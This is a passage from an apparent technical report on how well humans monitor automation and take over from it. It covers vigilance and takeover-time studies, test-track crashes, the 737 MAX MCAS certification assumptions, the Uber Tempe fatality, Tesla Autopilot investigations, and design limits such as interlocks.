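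A human monitor has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, decide what to do and act. If a car drifts towards a barrier, the driver must see the drift, realise that the automation will not correct it, choose between steering and braking, and carry out that choice. Vigilance experiments test noticing. Most takeover experiments sound an alarm, so the driver does not have to notice the problem unaided, and measure the total time for the other three steps. Diagnosis is the hardest step to isolate, but one set of test-track experiments came close to isolating it.

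### Noticing a rare fault

Norman Mackworth studied radar watchkeeping for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s. In his Clock Test, a pointer moved around a blank face in equal steps, one per second, and occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. Participants watched for two hours and reported the jumps. Their detection rate fell by about 10% within the first half hour and then declined more slowly.

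Bainbridge concluded from such studies that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Mackworth's figures don't support so strong a conclusion, since a loss of 10% still leaves a useful watchkeeper. But Mackworth's participants knew that jumps would come and saw several every half hour, whereas a pilot may go years without seeing a particular autopilot fault.

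In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people in four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulator. The participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at detecting its failures.

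When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. The loss therefore seems to come from how people divide their attention between tasks. They pay less attention to a task that the automation appears to be handling, which is sensible until the automation fails. Mackworth's participants also had only one task, yet their performance still declined, perhaps because a double jump is easy to miss and they had to watch for four times as long as one of these sessions.

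In later flight-simulation experiments, the automation failed only once across three sessions. High reliability of the kind found in real equipment severely impaired monitoring, and people monitored less well as they gained experience with the system. There are signs of the same problem outside the laboratory. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving* includes a survey of test operators who monitor driverless taxis. In it, 43.8% reported feeling bored and tired after an hour, though the survey did not measure whether they missed anything.

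### Taking over on request

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to read a newspaper or watch the automation, and to resume control when prompted in non-emergency conditions. According to Claims Journal (2017), the simulated car travelled at 70 miles per hour and the requests came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over. At that speed, the car covers about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 metres in the longer. Drivers who were reading took longer to respond, and their response times varied more.

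The 25.7 seconds shows how long a cooperative volunteer may take to respond to a request that seems routine, even when expecting another one within a minute. It does not measure how fast that driver could have reacted, because nobody had a reason to hurry. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the researchers urged designers to consider the whole range of times, not just the average.

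The largest pooled analysis is by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. They collected 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The averages ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and their overall mean was 2.72. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Where an experiment had compared two conditions directly, Zhang and colleagues calculated the difference:

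| Comparison within the same experiment | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time available, against shorter | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone, against not | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, against alert with no other task* | +1.19 s |
| Surrounding traffic, against none* | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task, against no task | +0.29 s |
| Takeover that the driver could anticipate, against a surprise* | −0.54 s |
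| Any takeover request, against none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, against the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, against a visual request only* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer experiments.

Takeover time measures when the driver acted, but not whether the action was right. Drivers who have more time take longer because they check the mirrors or adjust their seat before taking the wheel, so a longer takeover can be safer. Some experiments in the pool recorded fast responses that consisted of violent braking or steering.

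### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers in total. In two of them, with 76 drivers, the researchers staged a conflict that the automation could not handle. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) times each response from video of those 76 drivers.

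A safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation, following a lead car at up to 70 km/h. The researchers told participants to supervise continuously and intervene when needed, and gave objects in the lane as one example of when a driver would be needed. Participants who looked away too long or too often received reminders. After half an hour without incident, the test car came over a crest, and a stationary car or a garbage bag was visible about 11 seconds ahead. The lead car then hid the object until about three seconds before the test car would reach it, when the lead car swerved out of the lane. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

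Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object. All but one of the drivers had their eyes on the road in the last two seconds. Almost all of those who crashed (95%) said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. They had noticed the object but did not realize that the automation was not going to avoid it.

All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 who reported high trust in the automation's ability to handle the conflict. None of the other 30 crashed. But the drivers rated their trust after the event, when they knew how it had ended, so Pipkorn and colleagues claim only an association between trust and crashing, not that trust caused the crashes.

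*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared the two kinds of driving in a simulator where pedestrians and other hazards appeared. People supervising hands-off assistance made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and closer to a collision, than people driving manually. Most of the manual drivers had adjusted before the hazard became urgent.

The test-track result is a rare direct measurement of how much credit human monitoring deserves. Every car would have hit the object if its driver had not intervened, and 28% still did, so the drivers reduced the risk by a factor of about 3.6. Refinery engineers may credit an alarm and its operator with a factor of ten, and the autopilot example in the previous section implied a factor of 10,000. On the car standard's scale, 72% success falls in class C3, which allows no reduction in rigour. The researchers chose a hard scenario,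 and a warning or a few more seconds might have prevented most of these crashes. With only 76 people tested, the true crash rate in the same scenario could be anywhere from about 19% to 39%.

### The slow end of the distribution

The same 76 drivers show why an average response time is a poor basis for a safety claim. Each driver had about three seconds to respond, counted from when the lead car moved out of the way, and more than a quarter of them crashed. Among the 60 drivers in the later of the two experiments, the median driver began steering after about 1.4 seconds if hands-off driving was allowed, and after about 1.7 seconds if not. Those medians alone would suggest that drivers had roughly half the available time to spare.

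The drivers who hit the object were among the slowest to respond. About half of them never steered, and some never touched the wheel. A driver who never responds has no response time, so researchers have to make up a value or leave the driver out of the average. Zhang and colleagues point out that published means usually leave these drivers out, which makes drivers look faster than they were.

A group of drivers can respond faster on average and still crash more often. Suppose drivers have five seconds to respond. If 99 out of 100 respond in two seconds and the last, who is asleep, takes 30, the mean is 2.28 seconds and one car in 100 crashes. If all 100 take four seconds, none crash, even though the mean is much slower.

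In the pooled data, conditions with longer mean times also had a wider spread (correlation 0.82), so a change that lowers the mean will often shorten the tail too. But Zhang and colleagues note that accidents may come from delays beyond the 99.999th percentile, such as when a driver is asleep, and they decline to derive a safe time budget from their data.

Researchers still have to choose how much time to give drivers in each experiment, and their choices differ. In this literature, a "sufficient" time is one that is enough for most volunteers. *Assessing data imbalance correction methods and gaze entropy for collision prediction*, a driving-simulator experiment that recruited in autumn 2024, treats three seconds as critical and five as sufficient. *Highly automated driving* allowed eight. Zhang and colleagues summarise earlier reviews, one of which considered less than seven seconds too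 short for a fully distracted driver, while another considered ten adequate.

### Errors that come without an alarm

Takeover experiments usually begin with a request or with an obstacle in plain view. A controller can request a takeover only if something in the machine detects that it has reached its limits. A conventional autopilot has programmed checks for this, such as one for a lost sensor. A neural network produces a command even for inputs unlike anything in its training data, and nothing in the command shows that the input was unfamiliar. Designers can add a function that estimates how familiar an input is, but if it mistakes an unfamiliar input for a familiar one, the person monitoring gets no alarm.

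This makes diagnosis harder, as the ten-number network from the first section illustrates. When the network wrongly lowers the nose in a downdraught, the pilot sees the aircraft losing height, as expected in sinking air, and has no reason to suspect the autopilot until the aircraft fails to recover. Bainbridge described a related effect in process plants, where automatic control compensates for a developing fault and so hides it until the trend is beyond control. She advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

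Experience helps a driver less with a learned controller than with older equipment. A driver can learn that a certain cruise control ignores stationary cars, because it ignores all of them. A learned controller may respond to features of a scene that people do not notice, so two junctions that look alike to the driver can produce different commands. Some of its errors will repeat in recognisable conditions, such as low sun, and a manufacturer with a large fleet could find these and warn its customers. Warnings may not be enough, since the test-track drivers had heard about objects in the lane half an hour before they met one. A long run of correct commands is also the kind of steady performance that made Parasuraman's participants less likely to catch a failure.

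The monitor also has to judge whether the system's perception is better than their own. If the car brakes hard on a road that looks empty, the driver has to decide whether it detected a child they missed or braked for nothing. Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible when designers had installed a computer because human judgement was inadequate, since the monitor then has no standard for rejecting the computer's decisions.

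*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes one of the more realistic simulations of such errors. The researchers recorded how Volkswagen and Tesla assistance systems behaved on a winding country road, then programmed a simulator so that the car left its lane towards oncoming traffic in a bend or braked for no reason. They kept other vehicles in view to keep participants highly attentive throughout. This is reasonable for reconstructing accidents, but it means the results apply to alert drivers.

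### One operator for several vehicles

A remote operator may be responsible for several vehicles at once, an arrangement related to the remote assistance that commercial driverless fleets use. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compares ways for one person to control automated vehicles at road works, and measures performance when several vehicles send requests in parallel. It identifies problems that a driver in the vehicle does not have: the operator cannot feel the vehicle move or hear its surroundings, the connection adds delay, and switching between vehicles takes time. It also considers how many vehicles one person can manage and how many extra operators must stand by when one vehicle needs a takeover, both questions that earlier work left open.

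The number of vehicles one operator can look after depends on more than the average workload. Suppose an operator has ten vehicles, each of which needs help once an hour for three minutes. The operator is busy for 30 minutes of every hour, but if requests arrive at random, nearly half of them will come while the operator is dealing with another vehicle. A storm or a closed road can also affect several vehicles at once, so requests may cluster when each takes longest to resolve. The resulting delays are acceptable if a vehicle can stop safely and wait, but not if it needs an answer within three seconds.

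*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) tested displays for people who supervise autonomous ground and aerial vehicles during rare hazards. On a questionnaire, operators rated their own awareness higher with vibration cues, alone or combined with a visual display, than with the visual display alone, and workload did not increase. A higher rating does not establish that operators would intervene correctly more often, because people can look straight at a hazard and still misjudge what the automation will do about it, as the test-track drivers did.

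### What the countermeasures gained

**Gaze and hand monitoring.** A camera can track the driver's eyes and trigger a reminder when the driver looks away from the road. In the test-track experiments, an experimenter watched live video and triggered the reminders manually. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 28% of the drivers still crashed. Among drivers required to hold the wheel, 9 out of 30 crashed, compared with 12 out of 46 without that requirement.

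Gaze data may be more useful as an early sign of trouble. An earlier analysis of the same drivers, summarised by Pipkorn and colleagues, found that 70% of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the uneventful half hour. Requiring hands on the wheel can help with other kinds of error. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which drivers who ignored attention reminders had to hold the wheel, which led to more successful interventions when the car drifted out of its lane without warning. A driver already holding the wheel can correct a drift almost by reflex, but has to decide to steer around an obstacle.

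**Alerts.** In the pooled results, requests with sound and vibration worked clearly better than purely visual ones. Requests that also indicated the direction of the hazard did not shorten takeover times, although they may improve what the driver does next. Pipkorn and colleagues expect that a warning would have made drivers in their scenario respond sooner, but they did not test one. With a learned controller, an alert can help only with errors that the machine can detect.

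Practice works, at least in the short term, as drivers were about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. Zhang and colleagues recommend preparing and training drivers instead of inventing new alerts. Verbal instruction helped the test-track drivers much less, though most of them had attended a classroom session on the system's limits. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems. She also observed that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

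**Shared control.** Another approach is to give the person part of the work. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, experiments have established that occasionally returning control to the operator can prevent complacency. Drivers might also stay engaged if the automation kept to the lane less accurately. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers would then steer more and trust the automation less, but a car with less accurate steering would be hard to sell. Bainbridge advised against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it.

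*Adaptive automation* reverses the roles by having the person drive and the automation take over when an eye tracker detects that the driver is looking elsewhere. This avoids asking people to watch a machine that rarely makes mistakes. The study tested the concept in 350-second drives on an easy track with no traffic, obstacles or emergencies, and the tracker sometimes failed to detect the driver's eyes. The automation still had to drive without help while the driver looked away.

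### What short experiments leave out

Nearly all of the takeover experiments that Zhang and colleagues analysed used a simulator, and only five took place in a real car. Participants may respond less quickly in a simulator because a crash hurts nobody. They may also respond more quickly than ordinary drivers because they know that researchers are watching and that something is likely to happen. Practice may speed them up too, since the same participants went through several conditions in 92 of the 129 experiments, and many of the recorded takeovers were not their first of the day. Zhang and colleagues trust the direction of the effects found in simulators more than the exact takeover times.

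Participants' exposure to the automation is also very short. *How Can I Trust You?* compared early and late automation failures in 40 drivers, but the late failures came near the end of a drive of about 15 minutes. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 people without pilot training on a flight simulator, with 30 minutes of practice with the automation in the short condition and 60 in the long one. Parasuraman's participants became less vigilant within about 20 minutes. These results don't show what happens after five years of daily commuting. The decline in vigilance may level off, or it may continue as drivers find that nothing goes wrong when they look at their phones. Drivers could also learn where the system is weak through long use, which they cannot do in a single session.

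*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues against treating human variability mainly as a liability, because few human-factors remedies would work without people's ability to adapt. The test-track results offer some support, since 55 people avoided an object that the automation would have hit. An assessment that counts only human monitors' errors will miss these successes. But laboratory volunteers bring skills from years of manual driving, and *How Can I Trust You?* recruited only people who had held a licence for more than three years. Drivers who learn in cars that do most of the steering will have had less of that practice, and the experiments have not yet had such drivers to test.

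## Accidents in which the assumed human response did not come

The test-track drivers who hit an obstacle were volunteers in a staged conflict, but accident investigations examine how people acted in real emergencies. Detailed official findings exist for three groups of accidents in which safety depended on a person correcting the machine: the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test vehicle, and crashes of Teslas whose drivers were supposed to be supervising Autopilot.

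### What Boeing assumed about pilots

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both aircraft were 737 MAX 8s, and on both, a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading.

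MCAS had no learned component and ran as programmed on both flights. The accidents are still relevant to learned controllers because the safety assessment relied on assumptions about the crew that Boeing could also have made if MCAS had been a neural network.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the adjustable tail surface that trims the aircraft nose up or nose down. It operated only in manual flight with the flaps fully retracted, and a high reading from one of the two angle-of-attack sensors was enough to trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel. But if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds after they released the switches.

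The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reviewed how Boeing had assessed this function. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing graded unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as major, even if MCAS moved the stabilizer as far as it could. Four of the assumptions behind the assessment were about pilots:

- They readily recognise an uncommanded input and can override it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a specific procedure.
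- They do not need exceptional skill or strength to do so.
- They act immediately to reduce heavy control forces, by retrimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
- If trained, they follow the procedures they have memorised for the failure.

Boeing used these assumptions for the flight controls of all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. The memorised procedure in this case was for a runaway stabilizer. The pilots hold the control column firmly, disconnect the autopilot and autothrottle, use two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim motor, and then trim by hand with a wheel. Because the condition was graded as major, the ban on catastrophic single failures did not rule out a design that one faulty sensor could trigger.

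### A test with one symptom

Boeing tested the pilots' response in an engineering simulator by making the stabilizer move at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would command. The trim wheel turned, the column became heavier and the nose dropped. After deciding in March 2016 to extend MCAS to low speeds, Boeing had pilots evaluate the hazards again in a motion simulator and kept the same hazard grade.

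Boeing told the NTSB that it had wanted to evaluate pilots' response to the stabilizer movement, whatever the cause, so it never simulated a false angle-of-attack reading. In the real aircraft, such a reading triggers MCAS and also activates the stick shaker, which vibrates the captain's column to warn of a stall. It also makes the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagree, which brings up two more alerts. Neither the simulator test nor the part of the safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed included these additional effects.

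The test pilots therefore had one problem, with obvious symptoms. The accident crews had a stall warning, which pilots normally respond to by lowering the nose, while an automatic system was already lowering it. The earlier arithmetic about small trials does not apply here, because running the same test with 30,000 crews would not have shown Boeing how pilots respond when the alerts come together.

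The FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, to examine the certification. The JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) notes that Boeing did not identify MCAS as subject to section 25.1302, the rule on crew error, and that nobody assessed it for compliance or designed human factors tests for it.

Part of the explanation is that the MAX was a derivative of an older aircraft, and certification of a derivative concentrates on what has changed and the areas affected by the change. The angle-of-attack sensors had not changed and MCAS did not affect them, but they did affect MCAS. The process did not cover the effects of unchanged parts on changed ones, and JATR members recommended that it should.

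Information about MCAS had also reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that were not in contact with each other. The JATR thought that if the agency's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, the agency would probably have demanded further analysis, and would probably have learned from it that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface the pilots move with the column. Because the description of MCAS was removed from the draft operating manual, the FAA board that judges what training pilots need was not fully aware of MCAS.

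The JATR also objected to how Boeing's assessment calculated the probability of an MCAS failure condition graded hazardous, for which the limit is 10⁻⁷. The assessment multiplied the probability of the system failure by 10⁻³, the probability that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its flight envelope. The system could then meet the limit with a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴. In the JATR's view, the 10⁻³ came from guidance for choosing flight tests and was never intended for this kind of calculation.

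### Where the four seconds came from

Under FAA guidance, test pilots should wait before responding to a malfunction, to allow for an ordinary pilot's delay. They often assume one second to recognise the problem and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) found that manufacturers seemed to turn these times into a design assumption that pilots will respond correctly within four seconds.

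MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds the stabilizer would move 1.08 degrees, which a pilot should be able to overcome. On the accident flights, the first automatic input ran for nine or ten seconds, which at the same rate is about two and a half degrees. A separate test of how the aircraft handles when out of trim used only three seconds of movement at the slower rate of the ordinary electric trim, or 0.6 degrees.

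The JATR could not find any study that substantiated the FAA's times. The three-second figure dates back at least to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A manufacturer had to justify its assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second. Yet FAA experiments with private and other general aviation pilots had recorded delays of many seconds, and sometimes many minutes. A NASA study of working airline pilots also found times substantially longer than those in the guidance, even when the pilots expected the event. Unlike test pilots, airline pilots on routine flights do not know which fault is coming or what to do about it.

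### Three flights

The fault first appeared in flight the day before the Lion Air accident, on the same aircraft with a different crew. The left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and the stick shaker ran from take-off to landing. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew countered this and several more inputs with the trim switches before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then used the cutout switches to disable the electric trim. When he moved them back to normal, the problem returned almost at once, so he disabled the electric trim again. The crew went through three checklists and flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand.

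On flight 610 the next morning, the sensors disagreed by the same amount. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and later for its speed. MCAS trimmed the nose down, the pilots trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS trimmed it down again. The pilots extended the flaps, a setting in which MCAS does not operate, and retracted them almost two minutes later. Over the next six minutes, MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew kept countering these inputs but did not fully counter the last few.

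On Ethiopian flight 302, the sensors differed by 59 degrees. The captain partly countered the first MCAS input, which lasted nine seconds, and fully countered the second, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The pilots discussed the cutout switches and then, according to the flight data, used them. This stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric trim while the stabilizer was still pushing the nose down, so the crew had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The JATR points out that the force needed to turn the manual trim wheel rises with speed and with how far the aircraft is out of trim. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the crew had switched the motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down again, and the aircraft began its final descent.

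These crews had minutes to respond and spent them trying to work out what was wrong, so slow reflexes do not explain what happened. NTSB investigators found that the crews' responses differed across the three flights and that none matched Boeing's assumptions. Even the crew that landed safely needed several inputs to recognise what Boeing had expected any crew to recognise immediately.

### The redesign and the reforms

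The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020 with a redesigned MCAS. The new version compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once per high-angle event, and it cannot move the stabilizer too far for the pilots to hold the nose up with the column alone. These changes limit what MCAS can do in error, so they would help even if the crew never identified the cause. The FAA also required simulator training and revised procedures.

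Reforming the assumptions has taken longer. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. According to the FAA's summary (2021), the Act bans certifying an aeroplane unless the applicant has accounted for realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond to abnormal conditions. The provision, now in the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements*, also requires the assumptions to be based on test data, analysis or other technical validation, and to take account of the scientific consensus on response times. But the ban begins only on the day after the FAA issues certain regulations under another part of the same section, and until then the law does not oblige applicants to demonstrate anything about response times.

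GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023) states that manufacturers also had no guidance on how to validate such assumptions about crew responses in a hazard assessment, and proposes that the industry write its own method. In a literature review for the FAA, *Human Factors Information and Processes*, Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024) still listed the checking of applicants' response times and error rates as a research gap. They explain that the gap is hard to fill because the more specific a finding is, such as the number of seconds pilots take in a given situation, the less it applies to others. A new universal figure to replace the three seconds might therefore be just as misleading.

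*FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* (Broderick) reports that the FAA aimed to issue revised guidance on determining pilot reaction times by the end of 2025. It is unclear whether the agency has issued that guidance, or the regulations that would bring the ban into force. The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, a list last updated in November 2024, mentions closer evaluation of manufacturers' assumptions about response times but no published method. In August 2026, the FAA announced its approval of the smaller MAX 7 in a statement that mentions human factors work and changes to alerts but not response times (FAA, 2026).

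The alerts have firmer deadlines. Congress now requires new designs to have an alerting system that distinguishes warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew decide what to do first, although it exempted applications made before December 27, 2020. It made a separate rule for the MAX. In 2018, a Lion Air crew flew one all the way to Jakarta with a false stall warning they had no approved means of silencing. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) explains that MAX aircraft must get an enhanced angle-of-attack system and a means of shutting off stall and overspeed warnings, with deadlines that run from the certification of the largest model, the MAX 10. CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026) reports that the model was certified on October 20, 2026. Newly built aircraft must therefore comply from October 2027 and the existing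 fleet by October 2029, according to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*.

### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an experimental Uber vehicle hit and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's automated driving system was controlling the car, a modified Volvo. The single operator behind the wheel was responsible for watching the road and taking over when the system made a mistake.

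According to the NTSB's reconstruction, the system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 miles per hour. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the limit Uber had set, would have stopped the car from that speed in about 30 metres. But the system classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then several times as one or the other, and finally as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not provided for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

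At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system determined that a collision was imminent. It then did nothing for one second, a delay called action suppression that Uber had programmed because false alarms had been making the cars brake hard for no reason. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard, or the operator was supposed to take over. When the delay ended, a crash was unavoidable, and in such cases the system was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually instead of braking fully. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving, to prevent the two from interfering with each other.

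Each of these choices relied on the operator. She was streaming a television programme on a phone and spent about a third of the trip looking down. She last looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She braked after the impact. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe, and it named her distraction as the probable cause.

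The NTSB also held Uber responsible. The previous autumn, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, in effect assuming that one person could watch a mostly competent system for hours at night. It could have checked this assumption with the cameras that recorded its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Its self-driving unit had no safety division, and the NTSB considered its risk assessment and its precautions against complacency inadequate.

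After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, monitored its operators in real time, removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### Tesla's supervised driver assistance

Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but Tesla requires the driver to supervise it at all times. For years the car checked this mainly by detecting whether the driver's hands applied a slight turning force to the steering wheel.

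In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under the side of a truck that was crossing the highway. Neither the car nor its driver braked. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB concluded that force on the wheel is a poor measure of attention. In 2017 it recommended that carmakers find a better measure and prevent drivers from using such systems on roads the systems were not designed for. Later, in Mountain View, California, a Tesla on Autopilot steered into a damaged crash barrier while a game was running on the driver's phone. Tesla's monitoring had not detected his hands on the wheel in the last six seconds before the crash. Almost three years after the Williston crash, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing truck in Delray Beach, Florida, and again neither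 the car nor its driver braked.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, closed its first investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in January 2017 without identifying a defect. It opened another in 2021, after a series of crashes into stationary emergency vehicles, and reviewed 956 reported crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to respond. The agency judged that "foreseeable driver misuse" had played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

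In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, although it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update that added more prominent alerts, extra checks when drivers turn on automatic steering, and suspension of that feature for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and opened a new one into whether the remedy was good enough, because cars that had received the update were still crashing. It also noted that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could reverse it.

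Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also covers city streets, but the driver still has to supervise it. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into crashes in sun glare, fog and dust, one of which had killed a pedestrian. In October 2025 it opened a second investigation, into cars that ran red lights or entered the wrong lane. NHTSA is also examining whether drivers in these cases had any warning and enough time to intervene. In the Autopilot cases a truck or a barrier was in view for several seconds, but a driver has very little time to react when a car stops at a red light and then starts again before it turns green.

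### Were these failures of training or discipline?

One can reasonably argue that the people were at fault. Every 737 pilot learns the runaway stabilizer procedure, and the crew that flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before the accident used it successfully. The Ethiopian crew had more information than that crew, because on November 7, 2018, the FAA had ordered a flight manual change that described the symptoms of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to leave the cutout switches in cutout for the rest of the flight. When Ethiopia published its final report, US and French investigators objected that it paid too little attention to the crew's performance. Uber's operator broke a company rule against using phones, and the Tesla owners had agreed to keep their hands on the wheel.

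The crew who recovered are the best evidence for this reading, but that evidence is weaker than it first seems. They found the remedy partly by experiment, when the captain switched the trim back on and saw the fault return. They also had help from a third pilot, who was travelling in the cockpit, according to the Indonesian investigators' final report. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light, but not about the stick shaker or the trim. The next crew took over the aircraft with the fault still in it and no warning of what it could do.

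The FAA's change to the manual provides a rough test of whether instructions would have been enough. Four months later, a crew that faced the same fault used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was already far out of trim. Better training might have led them to restore the trim first, and the JATR recommended more emphasis on that step. But needing such training is far from the assumption that pilots would need no specific procedure.

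Poor discipline explains more of the car accidents. Aviation's rule on crew error excludes recklessness, and a regulator could argue that watching television while in charge of a test vehicle is reckless. But a company that knows people will do this has to plan for it, which is why NHTSA called the misuse of Autopilot foreseeable. Perfect discipline would not have solved the problem either, since the test-track drivers in the previous section crashed with their eyes on the road.

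An assessor who has claimed human credit needs to know how often drivers respond correctly, not whether a driver behaved badly, which a court may need to decide. A driver who fails through laziness lowers the rate of correct responses just as much as one who fails through confusion.

### The interventions nobody records

Accident records alone cannot show how often drivers fail to correct the automation's dangerous errors, because the number of successful corrections is usually unknown. A driver who corrects an error in time has no accident to report. Suppose investigators find ten crashes in which a driver failed to correct the automation. Drivers missed half of the dangerous errors if the automation made 20, but only one in 10,000 if it made 100,000.

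The Lion Air flight that landed safely is a rare case of a recovery that investigators could study in detail, because the same aircraft crashed the next day and its flight recorder still held the data. If an engineer had replaced the faulty sensor overnight, the only trace might have been a maintenance entry about airspeed and altitude alerts. One recovery in three flights is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often crews recover, since the first flight came to light only because the second crashed.

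Many Autopilot crashes go unrecorded, as do successful interventions by drivers. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly learned of crashes in which an airbag or a similar device had fired, and that only about 18% of crashes reported to US police involve an airbag. Cars without a working data connection may send nothing. The available data therefore understate both how often drivers failed as monitors and how often they succeeded, each by an unknown amount.

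Manufacturers could narrow the second gap, because a connected car can log every occasion on which the driver takes over. But drivers take over for many reasons, such as to change route or to park, so someone would have to judge what the car would have done if left alone. Aviation has flight recorders and confidential reporting schemes, but no routine count of the faults that crews corrected. Cardosi and colleagues recommended that the FAA look into compiling anonymous data on how pilots perform after a design has been approved, and on the problems they identify. With such data, an assessor could compare the response a manufacturer assumed with the one that crews actually gave, without waiting for an accident.

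## Designs that limit what a controller's error can do

How often people correct a machine in time matters less if the machine cannot do serious harm before they respond. Engineers built such limits into equipment long before computers, and most work the same way whether the error comes from a person, a program or a neural network. They are attractive for learned controllers because a designer can limit an error's effect without having predicted the error.

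### Fixed limits

An interlock prevents an action unless a stated condition holds. On a railway, for example, it keeps a signal at red until the points ahead are locked in position. The Therac-20, a radiotherapy machine, had hardware interlocks that stopped the beam when the settings were dangerous. The manufacturer left these out of its successor, the Therac-25, and relied on software. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. One of the programming mistakes responsible was also in the Therac-20, but there the interlocks prevented overdoses and the mistake only blew fuses.

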